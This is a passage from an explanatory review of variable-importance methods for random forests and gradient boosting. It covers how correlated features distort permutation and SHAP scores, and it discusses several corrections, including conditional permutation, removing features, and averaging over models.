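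The method was tested on 100 features and 5,000 cases. Two informative features had a correlation of 0.4 with each other and 0.8 with a third feature that had no effect. The measure of success was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every informative feature ranks above all the others.

| Type of features | Ordinary forest | Forest with local weights |
|---|---|---|
| Three possible values | 0.417 | 0.999 |
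| Continuous | 0.417 | 0.656 |

A ranking scores 0.417 if it puts the third feature first and the two informative ones next. The weights solved the problem for features with three values but only reduced it for continuous ones. Predictions for new cases were almost as accurate as before, with R² at most 0.018 lower. Both kinds of forest ranked the informative features almost perfectly when those features belonged to separate correlated groups.

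### Shuffling correlated features

Permutation importance has a different problem with correlation. If an analyst shuffles waist circumference but not weight, some cases will combine a very small waist with a very high weight. The training data contain no such people, but the forest still assigns them to leaves and makes predictions. Part of the loss of accuracy comes from these unrealistic cases, so the score can be too high.

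Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a test for unreliable permutation scores. It measures how far each shuffled case is from the training cases in the leaves it reaches, and compares these distances with those from shuffling an added column of random numbers that is independent of everything else. If shuffling a real feature produces clearly larger distances, its permutation score is unreliable.

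In a simulation with eight features, two of them correlated at 0.75, the p-values for the correlated pair were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median p-values for the six independent features were well above 0.5. In another simulation, six features were correlated in two groups of three and two were independent. Permutation importance ranked the two independent features last, but conditional permutation importance, which shuffles a feature only among cases with similar values of other features, ranked them first. The conditional score is slow to compute in large samples.

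The test fails when there are many features, because all the distances become similar. It therefore can't be used directly on gene data, where a study may have 136 patients and 12,600 genes. Foote and Krizanc suggest first combining the genes into a smaller number of groups.

Permutation importance can also be too low for correlated features. If several features carry the same information, shuffling one of them reduces accuracy only slightly because the forest can rely on the others. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by removing features instead of shuffling them. For each feature, the method leaves out all the other features that are correlated with it among cases with the same response. It then grows one forest with the feature and one without it, and scores the feature by the difference in accuracy.

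Zhou and his co-authors illustrate the method with measurements of wheat kernels from three varieties. Compactness, calculated from a kernel's area and perimeter, had a permutation importance near zero. The correction raised its score slightly and those of area, perimeter and groove length substantially. They judge these changes by what is known about wheat, so the example doesn't measure the correction's accuracy. They acknowledge that the method overestimates importance somewhat, because the omitted features carry information of their own.

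Conditional permutation and this correction push the scores of correlated features in opposite directions because they measure different things. Anyone who knows a kernel's perimeter and compactness can calculate its area, so area adds no information to them and its conditional importance should be close to zero. Without those two features, area helps to distinguish the varieties, so its score should be high. Before choosing a correction, an analyst has to decide whether the score should measure what a feature adds to the others or how useful it is without them.

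### Averaging over models

In gradient boosting, an arbitrary choice between near-duplicate features can reinforce itself. If the first tree splits on feature A instead of its near-copy B, it removes part of A's effect from the errors that the next tree has to predict. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* argues that the remaining errors slightly favour A, so later trees keep choosing it. In the paper's simulations, a single model of about 15,000 trees had the least reproducible SHAP rankings of all the methods tested.

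The proposed remedy trains 200 boosted models independently with different settings, limiting each tree to a random subset of the features. It keeps the accurate models, selects up to 30 that use the features differently, and averages their SHAP values. On a breast cancer data set where 21 pairs of features have correlations above 0.9, the average rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.925 with this method, compared with 0.376 for the best single model.

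Simpler methods did nearly as well. Retraining the same model with different random seeds and averaging the SHAP values reached 0.862 on the cancer data and matched the full procedure, at 0.977, on simulated linear data with a correlation of 0.9. An ordinary random forest reached 0.922 on the cancer data, presumably because it already averages independently grown trees.

A reproducible ranking isn't necessarily correct, since models trained on the same cases can pick up the same chance association. In its simulations, the paper measures accuracy against a target that divides credit equally within each correlated group. It acknowledges that other divisions are valid, and that if a model uses only A, an explanation that credits only A is legitimate.

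Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, recommend averaging the models' predictions and then explaining the combined model. They study SAGE and LOCO, a score that measures how much the loss increases when an analyst retrains the model without a feature. Averaging the scores of separate models leaves each model's prediction errors in place, whereas averaging the predictions reduces them. For LOCO with squared error, they derive

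$$\text{error}_{\text{combined}}\approx\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{B}\right)\text{error}_{\text{separate}},$$

where B is the number of models and ρ the correlation between their predictions. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, explaining the combined model leaves 55% of the error.

Paillard and colleagues applied this to blood proteins from 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They predicted body mass index from the 50 proteins most strongly associated with it, out of 2,922. Ten boosted models together explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for each model alone. Two proteins with known links to insulin and body fat, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, had clearer scores in the combined model. Averaging the models' separate scores instead gave error bars that largely overlapped zero for these proteins.

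The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. SHAP values are additive, so if all models use the same background sample, averaging their signed SHAP values gives exactly the SHAP values of the combined model. For scores based on squared errors or absolute values, it matters whether the averaging comes before or after the scoring, and these scores should be computed from the combined model.
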